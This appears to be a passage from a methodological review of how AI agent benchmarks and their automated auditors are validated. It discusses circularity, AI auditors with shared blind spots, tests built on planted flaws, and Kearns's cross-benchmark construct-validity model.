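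The ideas behind a checklist can also transfer to a new field when researchers use them to build a benchmark there. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites the validity problems that Zhu and colleagues found in agent benchmarks and presents 108 expert-written cases in scientific visualization, which means turning data such as medical scans or fluid simulations into images.

The design addresses both of Zhu and colleagues' conditions. For task validity, specialists wrote the tasks, and the agents work on them with the visualization programs that scientists use. For outcome validity, the benchmark combines a judge model with image comparisons, code checks and case-specific rules. Ai and colleagues also had 12 experts mark results independently of the judge to measure agreement, and tested whether rewording the judge's prompt changed its verdicts.

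The benchmark shows that the two conditions make sense outside software, but applying them narrowed what it could test. Visualization tasks often have several good answers, so Ai and colleagues included only tasks with explicit outcomes that a grader can check, and left out open-ended exploration. They say the ultimate goal of visualization is scientific insight, which is harder to grade than an image. A legal benchmark that followed the same approach might test whether an agent finds a clause in a contract, but not whether it gives sensible advice about signing. Because the builders applied the validity criteria to their own work, the study also can't show whether an outside assessor with a checklist would find the flaws that remain.

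### Circular tests and shared blind spots

Several checks were tested on benchmarks that were also used to develop them, a problem similar to testing a model on questions it trained on. Zhu and colleagues developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist partly by studying 17 benchmarks, then assessed ten of them. Tu and colleagues refined BenchGuard's list of flaw types while auditing ScienceAgentBench and BixBench, then measured its recall on the same two benchmarks. A list built this way will fit the flaws it came from and may omit flaws that are common elsewhere.

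*Benchmarks as Software* acknowledges a stronger case of circularity. Its audit reached 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the audit itself had first identified 14 of those 28 as needing repair. The figures are consistent with the audit flagging 35 tasks, 20 of them among the 28. If those 20 included all 14 tasks it had identified earlier, it found only six of the 14 that came from other people's reports, a recall of 43%. The test may not have reproduced every earlier discovery, so 43% isn't a measured result, but it shows how much the 71.4% could depend on the audit's own contributions.

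Published lists of flaws can also contaminate a test of a check. Auto Benchmark Audit found major flaws in both of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had described as examples of unreliable grading. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that the auditor didn't search the web or the projects' histories for these tasks. This rules out looking up the answer during the audit, but the model could have seen the tasks discussed in its training data.

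AI models now write benchmark tasks, audit them and compare the auditors' findings with known flaws. If the model that writes a task and the model that audits it misread a patient's note in the same way, the auditor will approve the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues used an auditor from another company, which should help, but the two models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

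BenchGuard's results on BixBench suggest that models miss some of the same flaws. The five models had strict recall between 33% and 54%. If their misses were independent, at least one model should have found about 95% of the flaws, leaving one or two of the 24 undetected. Together, the five found 83% and missed four. With so few flaws, the difference could be chance, or some flaws may be hard for any reader to find. Either way, a second and third AI auditor will probably add less than their individual recall suggests.

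Using several auditors is still worthwhile, because the best single model found only 13 of the 24. However, experts would have more work, with 383 findings to review from the five models on 50 tasks. Keeping only flaws that at least three models identified would reduce that work but lower recall to 46%. A majority vote would also have discarded a serious flaw in ScienceAgentBench, contaminated test data, which only Opus 4.6 found.

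### Better tests

Researchers could measure recall more directly by planting flaws. They would start with tasks that experts consider sound, then change a correct reference answer, remove a necessary instruction or give the agent access to the grader. The auditor would receive a mixture of altered and unaltered tasks without knowing which were which.

Suppose the test has 100 altered tasks and 200 unaltered ones. The auditor names the planted flaw in 80 of the altered tasks and wrongly flags 20 of the unaltered ones. Its recall and precision are both 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. But precision depends on how common flaws are. If only 5% of the tasks in a real benchmark are flawed, the same auditor will find 40 flawed tasks out of every 1,000 and wrongly flag 95 sound ones, for a precision of 30%. Reports should therefore include the false-alarm rate, which is more likely than precision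 to hold for a benchmark with a different share of flawed tasks.

The main weakness of planted flaws is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can make the test more realistic by using repaired benchmarks. An auditor would examine each task before and after repair, and would pass only if it named the flaw in the original and did not report it in the repaired version. For a medical benchmark, physicians could plant mistakes they have seen colleagues make, such as applying an outdated dosing rule.

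A similar method can test the grader itself. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that took the reference solutions for 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and removed one part of each. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Running the incomplete solution shows how the grader scores it, but someone still has to confirm that the missing part mattered. In medicine, an auditor could delete the warning about a drug interaction from a reference answer and see whether the score falls, but a clinician would have to decide whether the warning was essential.

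To avoid circularity, researchers should finalize the auditor's instructions before testing it on benchmarks that weren't used to develop it. Tu and colleagues partly did this by running BenchGuard on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs. BenchGuard reported 114 likely flaws across 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some of them but hadn't published a full review, so we can't calculate precision. A stronger test would have independent experts list the flaws in a new benchmark before the auditor sees it.

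Researchers should also measure whether two assessors reach the same conclusions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, two AI auditors based on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well on the main type of flaw in each of 89 tasks (kappa 0.80). Cheaper models agreed much less on whether a task's environment had changed since its release (0.21 to 0.41). High agreement makes an audit easier to reproduce, but both auditors can still be wrong. For a medical or legal checklist, it would be more useful to have two human experts apply it independently, then compare their findings with planted flaws.

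### Comparing many benchmarks at once

A benchmark might pass a perfect audit of every task and still not measure the ability its name suggests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looks for this problem by modeling the results of many benchmarks together. The approach comes from psychology, where researchers infer a trait from the answers to many imperfect questions. If several mathematics benchmarks have different faults, what their scores have in common may indicate mathematical ability better than any single score.

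Kearns combines two existing kinds of statistical model. Latent factor models explain scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply them to language models, the main "ability" is often a stand-in for size, because larger language models do better on almost everything. Scaling-law models include size but don't account for measurement error, so they tend to fit the quirks of the benchmarks used. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences its abilities, and its scores reflect those abilities plus measurement error.

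Kearns tested the model on results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The model fit the data better than latent factor models on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for language model size disappeared. Its ability estimates also predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law model did.

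Comparing a model's results across benchmarks provides a check that a task-by-task audit can't. Suppose a model does much better on one legal benchmark than other models of its size. If it also does unusually well on other legal benchmarks, it may be better at law. If it does so on only one, an auditor should check that benchmark for leaked questions, a shortcut or a faulty answer key, although the benchmark might also test a legal skill that the others leave out.

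Like Truong and colleagues' statistics, the method needs results from many systems, so it suits exam questions better than agent tasks. Pooling benchmarks reduces only the errors that differ between them, so if every medical benchmark in the collection used multiple-choice questions, skill at eliminating wrong options could still look like medical ability.
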